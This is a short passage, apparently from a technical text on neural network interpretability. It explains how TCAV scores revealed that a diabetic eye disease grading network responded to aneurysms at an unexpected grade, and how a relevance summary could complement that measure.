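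Doctors may have precise concepts that no clustering method would find. Kim and colleagues tested a network that graded diabetic eye disease. They found high TCAV scores for a type of aneurysm when the network predicted the mildest grade, although doctors associate that aneurysm with a more severe grade. The network often confused these two grades. A relevance summary could also measure how much the aneurysms contributed to the actual predictions, using the same concept vector in the formula for $R_v$. A high TCAV score with a low mean relevance would suggest that the network responds to aneurysms but few of the images contain them.
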